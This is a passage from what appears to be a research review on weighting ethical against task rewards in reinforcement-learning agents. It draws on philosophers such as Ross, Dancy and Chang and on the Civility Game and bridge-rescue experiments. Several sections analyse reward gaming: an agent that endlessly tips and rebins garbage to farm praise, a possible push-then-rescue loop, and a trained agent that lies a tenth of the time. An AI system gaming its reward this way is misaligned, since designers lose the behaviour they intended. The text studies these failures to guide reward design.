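Violation budgets and growing penalties still turn moral considerations into numbers. Some philosophers object to using numbers at all, or at least to keeping them fixed. They argue that what a promise, a death or a pleasure contributes to the rightness of an act depends on the circumstances, so no constant can represent it in every case.

A designer who uses a weighted sum usually computes two sums. The first combines different moral considerations into an ethical reward, and the second uses the ethical weight to combine that reward with the individual reward. Philosophers mostly discuss how moral considerations combine with each other, so their arguments apply mainly to the first sum, and only some of those arguments apply to the ethical weight.

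### Ross on competing duties

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed several duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, helping others and not injuring them. He called them prima facie duties, because each one makes an act right unless a more pressing duty opposes it. Ross did not rank them. He thought that keeping a promise usually matters a great deal, but that no general rule settles how pressing each duty is, so people have to judge by looking closely at each situation.

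Ross imagined that keeping a promise would bring one person 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would bring somebody else 1,001. He thought that one extra unit would not justify breaking the promise, though a much larger difference might. This example counts against the view that only the amount of good matters, but a weighted sum can accommodate it. If keeping the promise is itself worth 200 units, a person should keep it unless breaking it would do more than 1,200 units of good. The example therefore doesn't refute additivity, constant weights or a common scale.

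Ross's denial of a general rule could mean that each duty has a definite weight that nobody can state in advance, in which case the number exists but is hard for a designer to measure. It could also mean that the weight differs from one promise to the next, since a promise to return a book matters less than a promise to a dying friend. A designer could then set different penalties for different kinds of promise.

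### Kagan on adding up factors

The philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each plan to drown a young cousin. Smith holds his cousin under the bathwater. Jones finds his cousin unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought that Jones behaved as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan (1988) objected in *The additive fallacy* that one pair of cases can settle whether killing is worse than letting die only if a factor makes the same difference in every pair. That assumes an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor, and Kagan asked why the contributions should add up rather than, say, multiply. He also pointed out that somebody could find another pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die, and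 the same reasoning would then prove the opposite conclusion.

Self-defence shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker is chasing Anna along a cliff. She can push him over the edge, or keep quiet while he runs towards a drop he hasn't seen. If she may defend herself, killing him seems no worse than letting him die. If the other person is an innocent hiker, pushing him is much worse than failing to warn him. On an invented scale of wrongness, the four acts might score as follows:

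| | Anna lets the person die | Anna kills the person |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0 | 0 |
| Innocent hiker | 10 | 100 |

If the factors simply added together, killing would increase the wrongness by the same amount in both rows, but it adds 0 in one and 90 in the other. Anyone who thinks killing the attacker is slightly worse than letting him die can replace the zero for killing him with 5, and the amounts will still differ.

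The case refutes additivity for these two factors, but every act still has a place on a common scale, and the weights can even stay constant. Let $I$ be 1 for an innocent person and 0 for an attacker, and let $K$ be 1 for killing and 0 for letting die. The wrongness is then

$$10I + 90IK$$

A designer can treat "killing an innocent person" as a separate factor and add as before. But this makes the list longer, because ten yes-or-no factors can combine in 1,024 ways and any combination might need its own number.

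### Dancy on reasons that change direction

In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy argued that a consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Philosophers call this view holism and contrast it with atomism, the view that a reason has the same strength and direction in every case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* collects several of Dancy's examples. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if someone forced one to make it. A person's need for help is a stronger reason to help when nobody else is around, and a weaker one when the need is the person's own fault. Someone's enjoyment of an activity is normally a reason to help them do it, but it is a reason not to help if what they enjoy is humiliating people.

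Suppose a household robot gets 1 point of individual reward for each unit of its guests' enjoyment. A joke that humiliates one guest subtracts 20 points after the ethical weight is applied. If the joke would give the others 5 units of enjoyment, the sum is −15 and the robot keeps quiet. If a crueller audience would get 30 units, the sum is 10 and the robot tells the joke. On Dancy's view, the extra enjoyment makes the joke worse. A larger ethical weight could outweigh the enjoyment, but it could not make the enjoyment count against the joke, because each unit always adds 1 point.

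This argument therefore applies to the outer sum. If Dancy is right about the case, the weight on enjoyment is not constant. (Some philosophers who accept holism, including Garrett Cullity and Ralf Bader, deny that the example supports holism.) One can still add up the reasons within a single case at whatever strength they have there. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, defends a single scale in roughly this way. Each reason has a default weight that never changes, and its weight in a situation is a function of that default and the context.

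Dancy also defended particularism, the view that context matters so pervasively that no finite set of principles could describe its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the step from holism to particularism as doubtful. If particularism is true, no reward function a designer could write would be right in every case, but neither would a list of rules or any other finite program. Particularism therefore gives no special reason to abandon weights.

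### Chang on options that are on a par

Ross, Kagan and Dancy leave room for a designer to give each option a final number. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) challenges that too. Chang argued that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She called such options "on a par".

Suppose a charity can fund a hospice or a music school, and its well-informed trustees judge that neither is better. If the two were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But an extra £100 for the hospice does not do this, so the two were not equally good.

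If this is right, there is no common scale that gives each option a single number. Given two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and if they are equal, increasing one breaks the tie. Changing the weights, multiplying instead of adding, or letting the weights vary with context doesn't help. Strict priority has the same problem, because it also ranks any two options that do not tie on every objective.

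One reply is that the trustees don't know which option is better, or that "better" is vague in such cases. In *The Case for Comparability* (2023), Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl defend the traditional view that one of the two must be at least as good as the other.

Another reply is to use a range of weights instead of a single one. Suppose the hospice provides 10 units of comfort and 4 of learning, the school provides 4 and 10, and, with comfort weighted at 1, any weight on learning between 0.5 and 2 is reasonable. At 0.5 the hospice wins by 12 to 9, and at 2 the school wins by 24 to 18. If an option is better only when it has the higher sum at every reasonable weight, neither is better, and a small improvement to the hospice does not change this. Włodek Rabinowicz has proposed a related analysis, on which two options are on a par if people may reasonably prefer either.

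An agent with a fixed weight of 1.5 would always choose the school, by 19 to 16. In a single choice this is not a mistake, because no available option is better than the school. More generally, an agent whose weight lies within the reasonable range never chooses an option that another available option beats at every weight in the range. Parity is therefore a stronger objection to the weighted sum as an account of value than as a way of choosing. The problem appears over many choices, when the agent keeps funding schools and never funds a hospice.

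### Acts that go beyond duty

Heroism is also hard to represent with a single number for each option. Suppose a bystander can rescue a child from a burning building only by suffering severe burns. Most people think the rescue would be admirable and standing by would be permissible. If morality requires the option with the highest number, both options can be permissible only when their numbers are equal.

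Some philosophers therefore give every reason two weights. Its justifying weight helps make an act permissible, and its requiring weight helps make the alternatives wrong. In an illustration from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, while saving the child has 100 of each. Standing by is permissible because the justifying weight of avoiding the burns (500) exceeds the requiring weight of saving the child (100). The rescue is also permissible, because the justifying weight of saving the child (100) exceeds the requiring weight of avoiding the burns (5).

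The case refutes the assumption that each reason has only one weight, but both weights can still be constant and on the same scale. The distinction matters more for judging an agent than for training one, because the agent has to choose one of the permissible acts anyway.

### Putting the context into the ethical reward

A defender of the fixed ethical weight can accept most of these cases and build the context into the ethical reward. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, describes a case that shows how this works. A bomb will go off if two switches, in London and Chicago, point in opposite directions. Both now point up, and two villains who don't know about each other are each trying to get past the guards to one of the switches. People should panic if exactly one villain succeeds. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 for a villain who succeeds and −1 for one who fails. The weighted sum has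 to be negative when both succeed and when both fail:

$$w_1 + w_2 < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_1 - w_2 < 0$$

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no weights can satisfy both. But the villains' success matters only because the bomb might explode, so a designer could penalise the explosion instead, using one factor and one weight. Keeling accepts that this kind of reply is not obviously ad hoc.

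Keeling's main objection concerns simpler cases. Sometimes two reasons justify an act only together, and sometimes either is enough. In his model, both kinds of case require equal weights, so the sum is exactly 0 when only one of the two reasons is present. No single rule for ties can give the right answer in both. He argues that no plausible change to the model avoids this.

An example that Nair (2021) discusses in *"Adding Up" Reasons* suggests that the problem is less serious for a reward function. A film and a restaurant are on the far side of a toll bridge. Neither is worth the toll alone, but the two together are. If each is worth 6 points and the toll is 10, a driver needs both reasons to cross. If the toll were 5, either would be enough. The toll sets the threshold for crossing, and a designer can include a similar fixed penalty in the reward.

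Even careful defenders of adding up reasons restrict when it can be done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which reasons add up only if they do not overlap, do not derive from other reasons, and the context stays fixed. For example, an act may be wrong both because it would cause pain and because it would cause severe pain, but adding these reasons counts the same pain twice. Rodríguez Soto's ethical reward subtracts a point for every broken norm, so a designer who wrote separate norms against causing pain and causing severe pain would also count it twice.

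With a free choice of ethical reward, a fixed weight can represent any goal that fits in a single reward. Let $T$ be the reward that a perfect moral judge would give for each action in each state. For any positive weight $w$, the designer can set

$$R_e = \frac{T - R_0}{w}$$

and the weighted sum will equal $T$. In the case of the cruel joke, the ethical reward would first cancel the points for the guests' enjoyment and then subtract more points the more they enjoyed it.

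This reply works, but it makes the ethical reward depend on the individual reward. The ethical reward therefore no longer measures only the moral quality of the act, and the designer has to rewrite it whenever the task rewards change. The weight can be any positive number, because $T$ now contains all the moral judgement. The agent must also be able to observe the relevant context, such as whether somebody made a promise under threat. No choice of $T$ can represent parity, since $T$ is itself a single number.

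If the designer only wants the robot never to tell cruel jokes, a weight above the Spanish group's threshold is a simpler answer, provided the conditions of their theorem hold. The robot then won't tell a cruel joke, whether the guests' enjoyment counts for or against telling it.

### Conditions for adding

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is a standard account of when it is legitimate to add separate scores. For choices without risk among three or more objectives, the main condition is that the trade-off between any two must not depend on the levels of the others. For example, how much a passenger would pay for comfort must not depend on how fast the car is going. Dancy's case violates a basic part of this condition, because more enjoyment is better when the joke is harmless and worse when it is cruel.

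Reinforcement learning maximises an expected total, so it needs a stricter condition, which Keeney and Raiffa call additive independence. Preferences between gambles may depend only on the chances of each result for each objective taken separately, and not on which results occur together. Suppose two robots each complete half of their deliveries and injure somebody on half of their trips. Robot X injures people only on trips where the delivery fails. Robot Y injures people only on trips where it succeeds. A delivery is worth 10 points, and an injury subtracts 20 after weighting:

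| | Half of trips | Other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot X | Delivers safely: 10 | Fails and injures: −20 | −5 |
| Robot Y | Delivers and injures: −10 | Fails safely: 0 | −5 |

The robots tie at every weight because they deliver equally often and injure people equally often. But if the designer thinks a delivery that injures somebody is worth nothing, Robot Y's successful trips are worth −20, its average drops to −10, and the designer prefers Robot X. This is a failure of additivity in the outer sum, which no ethical weight can correct.

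Keeney and Raiffa also describe a weaker condition that allows for this preference. It requires that preferences between gambles on one objective stay the same whatever the fixed level of the other. The utility of a result then has the form

$$u = k_0u_0 + k_eu_e + ku_0u_e$$

where $u_0$ and $u_e$ are the utilities of the individual and ethical results. The constant $k$ determines how much the value of success depends on how the agent behaved. Additivity fails, but all three weights are constant. The designer would have to apply the formula to each trip before averaging, as Singh and colleagues did with their per-episode utility.

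### Exchange rates in moral judgements

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can argue that people who reject fixed weights already use them. Threshold deontologists, for example, forbid killing one person to save two but may allow it to prevent a catastrophe, so their answer must change at some number of lives. That number seems to imply an exchange rate between a killing and lives saved.

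A judgement about one choice implies a rate for that choice, but not the same rate for every choice. If it takes 1,000 lives saved to justify one killing, a constant rate requires 2,000 to justify two. Somebody who thinks two killings require 3,000, perhaps because each killing makes the next one worse, can judge both cases clearly without having a constant rate.

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 provides a better argument. Harsanyi wrote about people's interests, but the mathematics also applies to rewards. Suppose a designer's overall preferences between policies satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the designer is indifferent between any two policies with the same expected individual reward and the same expected ethical reward. The designer's preferences must then match a weighted sum of the two expected rewards, with constant weights.

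Parity conflicts with completeness, because when two options are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other. The designer who prefers Robot X to Robot Y rejects the assumption about indifference. Kagan's and Dancy's cases need not conflict with any of the assumptions if the rewards already account for context, so their arguments are more a reason to write the rewards carefully than a reason to reject the outer weight.

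### Reasons in place of weights

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, bring this philosophical work to reinforcement learning by asking whether a reward can count as a reason for or against an action. They see two difficulties. First, an action usually has several reasons for and against it, while an ordinary agent receives one reward. Second, reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, so they should be more than numbers that can always be added up.

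They offer criteria for judging existing algorithms rather than proposing a new one, and favour systems that can explain an overall verdict by the particular reasons behind it. For example, somebody was right to break a promise to meet a friend because a child was drowning. The promise still counts, so the friend deserves an apology.

Knoks and Slavkovik also want to keep moral considerations separate from the agent's own goal. They criticise an earlier Pac-Man system by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues because the reward it learned from demonstrations mixes game points with moral penalties, leaving no separate standard for judging whether a policy is moral. On this point, they support designs with two rewards.

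The 2026 method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues does better by this standard because it has a separate reward for each moral value. But the method puts the values in a fixed order, and Knoks and Slavkovik object that the values' relative importance should depend on the situation. A child's welfare matters more than a promise when the child is drowning, but not when the child wants an ice cream. The order can also place the agent's own achievement above some moral values, so the agent may sometimes put its task before morality.

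The objection about order is right if "welfare" covers both drowning and ice cream. A designer could answer it by separating threats to life from minor benefits and ranking them differently, which again builds the context into the ethical reward. The objection is also not to numbers in general, since Knoks co-wrote a paper with Benoît Alcaraz and David Streit, *Estimating weights of reasons using metaheuristics* (2024), on using computer search to find numerical weights for reasons.

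Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), replaces the ethical weight with a system that learns reasons. An agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It might knock people off the bridge, and anyone who falls into the water will drown unless the agent rescues them.

The agent reasons with default rules, which lead from a fact to an obligation but allow exceptions. For example, if somebody is in the water, the agent ought to rescue them, and if somebody is on the bridge, it ought not to push them off. When it cannot meet both obligations, it follows the higher-ranked rule. The agent learns the rules and their ranking from a moral judge, such as a group of people with a stake in the system. If the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and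 the agent adds the missing rule.

Separate components carry out the obligations. One component can block actions that would push somebody off the bridge, while a neural network learns how to perform a rescue. The agent can therefore explain a detour by pointing to the person in the water, whereas an agent with a weighted sum could only report that the detour had a higher total.

The ranking does not account for how many people an action harms. An agent that has learned to put rescue first is allowed to push one person off the bridge to reach somebody who is drowning. The same ranking would let it push off five people, unless the judge taught it another rule. A weighted sum would count the five automatically. Dargasz discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities. If the ranking stays the same in every situation, it also has the fault that Knoks and Slavkovik found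 in the fixed order of values.

### Virtues in place of weights

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) calls for agents with stable good habits, in the tradition of virtue ethics. Ghasemi and Crowley, who also co-wrote the Craftax study, argue that rules break down in ambiguous or changing situations, and that a single reward hides moral trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit its flaws. They would test an agent by changing its incentives or partners and checking whether a trait such as honesty persisted.

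Their proposal is a research programme rather than a tested system. Agents would learn from imperfect examples of good conduct and keep separate rewards for different virtues. In one suggested design, a filter first removes actions that break strict safety rules. Another component then chooses between a policy based on virtues and one based on outcomes, depending on the situation.

Ghasemi and Crowley also recommend an existing method that keeps the agent close to a model of virtuous behaviour. The agent maximises

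$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

where $L$ is the mean squared difference between the agent's probabilities of choosing each action and those of the model. Suppose the model is honest 90% of the time and the agent gains 1 point whenever it lies. If the agent is honest with probability $p$, it maximises

$$(1-p) - \lambda(p-0.9)^2$$

and the best choice is $p = 0.9 - 1/(2\lambda)$. It is honest 40% of the time at λ = 1 and 80% of the time at λ = 5. Even with a very large λ, it would still lie about a tenth of the time, because the model does.

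The weight λ is also fixed, but it multiplies the distance from a virtuous policy instead of a penalty for each wrong act. Ghasemi and Crowley call it a dial between task competence and moral conformity. They leave open whether any such design can avoid turning all its ethical guidance back into a single reward. If none can, they suggest, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning.

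## How small changes in the weight or the task change behaviour

Vamplew and colleagues complained that behaviour under a weighted sum depends heavily on the scale of the rewards, and the Spanish group replied that this dependence ends once the weight passes the threshold. Both are right about the optimal policy, which changes suddenly at a few weights and stays the same in between. It is harder to tell whether a designer can avoid the sudden changes when the agent learns imperfectly and the task changes.

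### Steps and margins

In the thesis version of the Civility Game, the Unethical policy is worth (4.67, −0.5), the Regimented policy (1.43, 0.12) and the Ethical policy (0.59, 0.24). The table shows which policy is best at each of five weights and how much its weighted sum exceeds the runner-up's.

| Weight | Best policy | Weighted sum | Lead | Ethical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Unethical | 2.17 | 0.14 | −0.5 |
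| 5.5 | Regimented | 2.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 6.9 | Regimented | 2.258 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 7.1 | Ethical | 2.294 | 0.012 | 0.24 |
| 10 | Ethical | 2.99 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Raising the weight from 5.5 to 6.9 does not change what the agent should do, but raising it another 3%, to 7.1, doubles the ethical value and cuts the individual value by more than half.

These steps occur because the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Each policy's weighted sum is a straight line when plotted against the weight, and the agent chooses the policy whose line is highest. Where two lines cross, the best policy changes without a jump in the total. At a weight of 7, for example, Regimented and Ethical both have a sum of 2.27. A designer would therefore have to track the two values in the sum separately to notice the change.

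The lead of the ethical-optimal policy over a rival is the difference between their weighted sums. Suppose the agent loses $L$ of individual value by behaving ethically and gains $G$ of ethical value. The lead is then

$$wG - L = (w - w^*)\,G, \quad\text{where } w^* = L/G$$

Here $w^*$ is the weight at which the two policies tie. Against Regimented, $L$ is 0.84 and $G$ is 0.12, so $w^*$ is 7 and every extra unit of weight adds 0.12 to the lead.

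An agent that only estimates these sums can pick the wrong policy if its errors together exceed the lead. At a weight of 7.1, this happens if the agent overestimates Regimented by slightly more than 0.006 and underestimates Ethical by the same amount, an error of about 0.3% in each. At a weight of 10, equal errors would each have to exceed 0.18, or about 6%.

At a weight of 7.1, an agent that mistakenly settles on Regimented gives up only 0.012 of its total, about half a per cent, but loses half of its ethical value, which is a large loss to the designer. The Spanish group chose the lowest weight that satisfies the theorem, which is therefore the least reliable of the weights that do so for an agent that learns imperfectly.

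### What moves the threshold

Because the threshold is a ratio of individual loss to ethical gain, it changes with the scale of either reward. If the designer doubles the travel rewards in the Civility Game, the threshold doubles to 14. An agent with a weight of 7.1 would then do best by throwing the garbage at its neighbour, since the Unethical policy earns the most reward until the weight reaches about 10.5. Multiplying the ethical rewards by ten instead lowers the threshold to 0.7, as in the first version of the game.

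A designer who knows about a change of scale can easily correct for it by multiplying or dividing the weight once, without analysing the environment again.

A new option is harder to allow for. Suppose somebody installs a second bin closer to the agent's route. Its lid is broken, so the designer gives slightly less praise for using it, and the policy of using it is worth (1.43, 0.239). Compared with this policy, the ethical-optimal one still loses 0.84 of individual value but gains only 0.001 of ethical value, so the threshold rises from 7 to 840. Even the cautious designer's weight of 34 would now lead the agent to use the bin with the broken lid.

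However, the threshold is so high only because the new policy is almost as ethical as the best one. The agent fails the group's definition of ethical behaviour by using a slightly worse bin, which few people would consider a serious wrong. A high threshold can therefore result from either a trivial wrong or a tempting one.

The same algebra limits how far an agent can fall short when its weight is below the threshold. If a policy is optimal at weight $w$, its ethical value is below the maximum by at most the individual value it gains divided by $w$. No policy in the Civility Game earns more than 4.67 on the task, which is 4.08 more than Ethical earns, so the shortfall is at most

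$$\frac{4.08}{w}$$

The largest possible shortfall is 0.12 at a weight of 34 and about 0.04 at a weight of 100. Hitting the neighbour every time the Unethical policy does would be a shortfall of 0.74, so it is impossible at either weight. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's, but it still holds if new options are added, as long as none of them earns more than 4.67. It stops applying if somebody offers the agent a large bonus for misbehaving.

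### Two thresholds on one bridge

To compare the Spanish group's method with the reason-based design, Dargasz computed thresholds for the bridge environment and trained agents with them. The main test uses a seven-by-seven grid. One person crosses the bridge while another walks along the lower shore and falls into the water at a dangerous spot. The agent gets 1 point for delivering its package. The ethical reward is 1 point for a rescue and −1 for pushing somebody off the bridge.

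The algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 for the starting state alone and 3.56 for all states together. In the most demanding state, the agent is about to reach its goal and has to turn back because somebody is drowning. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* requires a weight that works in every state, so 3.56 is the relevant figure for the theorem.

Discounting explains why turning back requires so much weight. Suppose the agent is one step from its goal, can reach the drowning person in 10 steps and would need another 10 to return. Delivering now earns 1 point and ends the episode. Turning back earns the rescue reward on the tenth step and the delivery reward on the twentieth, so the agent prefers it only if

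$$w\gamma^{9} + \gamma^{19} > 1$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, which Dargasz used in training, the weight has to be above about 2.2, or above about 4.2 if each leg takes 15 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the shorter legs, a weight of 0.19 is enough. Engineers often choose the discount factor to help an agent learn, but here raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the required ethical weight by a factor of about twelve.

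Exceeding the lower figure, 0.53, may not be enough even if the agent always starts in the same place. With a weight of 0.6, the optimal plan from the start is ethical. But if a learning error or an unexpected obstacle takes the agent off that plan and leaves it beside its goal, it may deliver the package and let the person drown. The higher weight ensures that ethical behaviour remains the best choice after something has gone wrong.

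Even the higher figure depends on which states the designer considered. There were too many states to list by hand, so Dargasz sampled them by placing the agent and the people at random, taking random actions and recording the resulting states. If the sample missed a state in which ethical behaviour loses even more individual value, the true threshold is above 3.56.

Dargasz reports training the agent at a weight of 3.45, just below the computed threshold, though one of the two figures may be an error. After 30,000 training episodes, the agent delivered its package in all 1,000 test episodes, pushed nobody, and made 874 rescues in the 874 episodes in which somebody ended up in the water. It learned to wait one step for the person on the bridge to move on, since it could still reach the other person in time.

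This record shows that a weighted sum can produce careful behaviour, but it does not confirm the threshold. If the agent was trained at 3.45, the missing 0.11 matters only in states that require a weight between 3.45 and 3.56. An agent that heads for the water early will seldom be in one of those states, so a thousand successful tests can easily miss a failure there.

### When the layout changes

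Dargasz also changed the environment after training. In one pair of layouts, the spot where people fall into the water moved from the shore to a bridge. In another, a person who permanently blocked the left of two bridges moved to the right one. For each changed layout, Dargasz computed a new weight, tested the old agent, and then trained a new one.

| Layout | Computed weight | Agent | Deliveries in 1,000 episodes | Rescues | Pushes |
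|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger on shore | 1.95 | Trained here | 1,000 | 877 of 877 | 0 |
| Danger on bridge | 2.2 | Trained on previous layout | 1,000 | 61 of 791 | 7 |
| Danger on bridge | 2.2 | Trained here | 1,000 | 817 of 817 | 0 |
| Left bridge blocked | 1.95 | Trained here | 1,000 | – | 0 |
| Right bridge blocked | 2.49 | Trained on previous layout | 477 | – | 195 |
| Right bridge blocked | 2.49 | Trained here | 1,000 | – | 0 |

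Dargasz concludes that neither the old weight nor the old agent carries over to a new layout. The table provides strong evidence about the agents but little about the weights, because nobody trained a new agent in the changed layout with the old weight. The failures could have come entirely from the old agent's habits, such as going to the place where people used to fall in. The second old agent also failed at its own task more than half the time, which looks more like confusion than a preference for delivery over safety.

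The computed weights changed by only 13% in one pair and 28% in the other. A designer who had chosen a weight of 3, which is higher than all four, would not have needed to recalculate it. The agent would still have needed retraining, because a higher weight contains no information about where the danger has moved.

Recalculating may also be impractical. On a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges and four people, the computation exceeded Dargasz's two-hour limit. Dargasz adds that the procedure does not apply directly when actions have random outcomes, and that estimating the probabilities would increase the computing time and lose the formal guarantee.

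### When a risk changes slightly

A small change in the agent's circumstances can also make its behaviour change abruptly. Dargasz's standard of moral robustness requires an agent's behaviour to change in proportion to morally significant changes in its circumstances. A weighted agent might fail this standard if it switched from waiting to pushing when a swimmer's chance of drowning at each step rose from 10% to 11%. Dargasz argues this but did not train a weighted agent under those conditions.

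For example, suppose somebody on the bridge stands in the agent's way, and pushing past has a 50% chance of knocking that person off, for a penalty of 1 point. A rescue is worth 6.6 points, ignoring discounting, and the agent can reach the swimmer in three steps if it pushes past or four if it waits. At a drowning risk of 10% per step, pushing past raises the swimmer's chance of survival from 65.6% to 72.9%. This improvement is worth 0.48 points, which is less than the expected penalty of 0.5, so the agent waits. At a risk of 11%, the improvement is worth 0.51 points, so the agent pushes past.

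Raising the ethical weight would not prevent this jump. The penalty for pushing and the reward for rescuing are both part of the ethical reward, so the weight multiplies them equally. The Spanish group's reply to the sensitivity objection covers conflicts between ethics and the task, but not conflicts between two moral considerations.

A defender of the weighted sum can say that any agent with two options has to switch somewhere, and that near the switch the options are almost equally good. The alternative is an agent that never switches, such as Dargasz's reason-based agent, which always puts rescue first whatever the odds. At a drowning risk of 10%, it made 761 rescues and pushed 456 people in 1,000 tests that began with a conflict between the two duties. A second set of tests, apparently at 11%, produced 719 rescues and 458 pushes. At 30%, it made only 413 rescues but still pushed 450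 people. At some point the small chance of a rescue may no longer justify the risk to the person on the bridge, and this agent cannot take that into account. Dargasz agrees that the odds should arguably matter.

### The costs of a very large weight

If the exact threshold is hard to find, a designer might choose an enormous weight instead. Under the theorem, this does not harm the optimal policy, but it may harm learning, and it makes any flaw in the ethical reward matter more relative to the task.

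A larger weight will probably slow learning. Suppose an agent compares two lawful routes that differ by 1 point, and its random exploration causes a violation in 5% of episodes on either route. Each violation subtracts $w$ points, so chance violations make the episode totals vary widely. At a weight of 10, the agent needs about 38 episodes on each route to estimate the difference with a standard error of half a point. At a weight of 1,000, it needs about 380,000, because the number grows with the square of the weight. These figures are for an agent that judges each route by its average total reward, and more efficient algorithms may need fewer episodes.

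The Craftax results of Singh and colleagues suggest that a moderately excessive weight is tolerable. Their largest weight was about 40 times the level at which killing stopped increasing the agent's total reward, yet the agents with the strictest weights scored about as well as the strict per-episode agent, which trained on a different reward. Most of the lost score therefore probably came from giving up the kills, not from the excess weight. These results don't show that a weight 10,000 times that level would also be tolerable.

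A large weight on ethics can also make an agent avoid normal activity that carries a tiny risk of a violation. When a safe way of doing the task exists, a large weight does not by itself make inaction optimal. In the Civility Game, the best policy at a weight of 7,000 still takes the agent to work. In Neufeld's small Pac-Man game, however, the weighted agent ate one ghost in 1,000 games even when the supervisor blocked forbidden moves, because it collided with the ghost just as it ate the power pellet. If each ghost subtracts 1 ethical point, this risk lowers the weighted sum by 0.001$w$ per game. If avoiding the pellet lowered Pac-Man's score by 10 points, an agent with a weight of 500 would accept the risk, and one with a weight above 10,000 would avoid the pellet.

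The experimental evidence for inaction comes from strict priority, which a weight approaches as it grows without limit. Neufeld's thresholded agent stood still in the larger maze, while the weighted agent kept playing. Dargasz found a milder form in a weighted agent. While somebody in the water was waiting for help, the agent walked around its own delivery point, probably because a delivery would have ended the episode and any chance of a rescue. The weight in that test was only 2.39, so the avoidance came from the rules of training, not from an excessive weight.

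A large weight also magnifies mistakes in the ethical reward. Suppose a delivery robot's camera wrongly reports a collision on one in 1,000 trips along a busy street. Each report subtracts 1 ethical point. A quieter route avoids the false reports but earns 2 fewer points of individual reward. The robot should take the busy street, and at a weight of 10 it does, because the false reports lower its total by only 0.01 per trip on average. Above a weight of 2,000, it takes the quieter route to avoid collisions that never happen. This hypothetical calculation applies to any detector that sometimes reports a violation by mistake.

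### Collecting praise

Bonuses for good deeds create a further problem, because an agent may be able to earn them repeatedly. Suppose the agent in the Civility Game can tip the garbage out of the bin and put it back in every two steps. If it does this forever, it never reaches work, and its individual value is −1/(1 − 0.7), or about −3.33. Its ethical value is 0.24/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.47, nearly double that of the Ethical policy. The two policies tie when

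$$w = \frac{0.59 + 3.33}{0.47 - 0.24} \approx 17$$

With an ethical weight below 17, the agent bins the garbage once and goes to work, but with a weight above 17 it stays at the bin permanently. The cautious weight of 34 would therefore be too high, even though it looked harmless in the earlier calculation.

The theorem still holds in this example. The group defines an ethical policy as one that collects as much praise as any policy can, so endless binning is now the ethical policy and 17 is its threshold. The group's separation of praise from penalties does not help, because binning garbage breaks no norm however often the agent does it.

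Dargasz's main test came close to this problem. The weighted agent learned where the person on the shore would fall in, went there before delivering its package, and waited for the fall so it could rescue them. The reward gave it no reason to warn the person, even if it had been able to, though its waiting can be seen as admirable readiness. The agent also had no reason to push people in to rescue them, because a push subtracted as much as a rescue earned, and the rescue counted for less because it came later. If a rescue had earned 2 points, an agent that could push somebody in and rescue them five steps later would have gained about 0.18 ethical points each time. Increasing the ethical weight would have strengthened this incentive.

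The agent does not appear to have collected the rescue reward more than once per episode. It made exactly as many rescues as there were episodes with somebody in the water, and the settings kept anyone who left the map from returning during that episode. So the experiment shows an agent waiting for a chance to do good, but it doesn't test whether an agent would do so indefinitely.

The simplest protection is to leave out the bonuses, as the restraining bolts do. Singh and colleagues also used only penalties, so that the agent could not exploit the ethical reward as a second source of points. However, a reward made up only of penalties does not distinguish between doing what is required and doing something praiseworthy.

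### How much a safety margin covers

A margin above the threshold protects against moderate changes in scale and task layout. In the bridge tests, a weight of 5 would have exceeded every threshold Dargasz computed, and would still have done so if the delivery reward had been 40% higher.

How well it protects against learning errors depends on which value the agent gets wrong. Let $\delta_0$ be the largest error in its estimates of individual value and $\delta_e$ the largest error in its estimates of ethical value. In the worst case, both errors favour the rival policy, and the ethical-optimal policy still comes out ahead only if

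$$w > \frac{L + 2\delta_0}{G - 2\delta_e}$$

Errors about the task increase the numerator of the required weight, so a larger weight can always make up for them, but errors about ethics reduce the denominator. In the Civility Game, a task error of 0.1 raises the required weight from 7 to about 8.7. Adding an ethical error of 0.01 raises it to 10.4, and adding one of 0.05 instead raises it to 52. At 0.06 the denominator is zero and no weight is large enough, because the agent can no longer tell which policy is more ethical. A mistake in the ethical reward has the same effect, and more training will not remove it.

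If the agent can also empty and refill the bin, the weight has to stay below 17, or the agent gets trapped there. With an ethical error of 0.01, the weight must also be above 10.4 to keep the agent from settling for Regimented, so any weight between 10.4 and 17 works. With an error of 0.05, it must be above 52, so no weight meets both conditions.

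## Whether a weight can produce moderate behaviour

A designer who wants ethics to come first needs a weight above the threshold. Another may want a compromise, in which the agent gives up some but not all of its task reward to behave better. People often call this graded moral reasoning, a phrase that can also mean ranking wrongs by their seriousness.

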